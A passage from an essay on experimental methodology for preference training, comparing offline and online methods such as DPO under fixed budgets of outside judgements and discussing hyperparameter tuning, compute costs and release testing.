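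A related design would count training and selection against a single budget, as *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* does. Each round of its method uses 10,000 interaction steps for fine-tuning and 10,000 for evaluation, out of a total of 160,000. In preference training, an offline team and an online team could each receive 38,640 outside judgements. The offline team would use all of them to test 48 models, while the online team would test eight models and train on the remaining 32,200 judgements. The result would help a team decide how to use its judgements, but it could not test premise 5 because the two teams would select from different numbers of models.

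### Objections to stricter reporting

Nobody can fully count the tuning that a paper inherits through its default settings and search ranges. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) searched the ranges given in each method's own paper "to ensure a fair comparison", which meant three settings for DPO and twelve for R-DPO. But a fair comparison doesn't need a complete tuning history. If researchers draw every method's settings at random from a wide range, a budget of one trial per method measures a typical configuration instead of an already tuned default, and most of the inherited advantage disappears. The choice of range still matters, but readers can check whether the best settings lie at its edge. Testing on new prompts removes any advantage the defaults had from happening to suit the old prompts.

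Equal tuning also takes a lot of computing. Four repeats of the experiment above would need 384 training runs with one online method. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed one to two GPU-days per run, so the repeats would take roughly 400 to 800 GPU-days, compared with 651 for their whole study. Online runs would take longer. However, only one group has to run this experiment. An ordinary paper can train eight configurations per method and publish curves that stop at eight, with no extra training. Scoring two final models with a second judge would add about 40 dollars at Arena-Hard's price of 20 dollars per evaluation.

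A company that can test its models before release has no reason to stop, and the protocol doesn't require it to. It still needs the curves, because the best method depends on how many models it can test. In the invented example, it should choose the online method if it can test only one model, but has little reason to prefer either method if it can test eight. The curves are less useful where testing can do harm, as in medicine or autonomous driving. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their method considers only the best result, so it leaves out any damage worse candidates do during testing.
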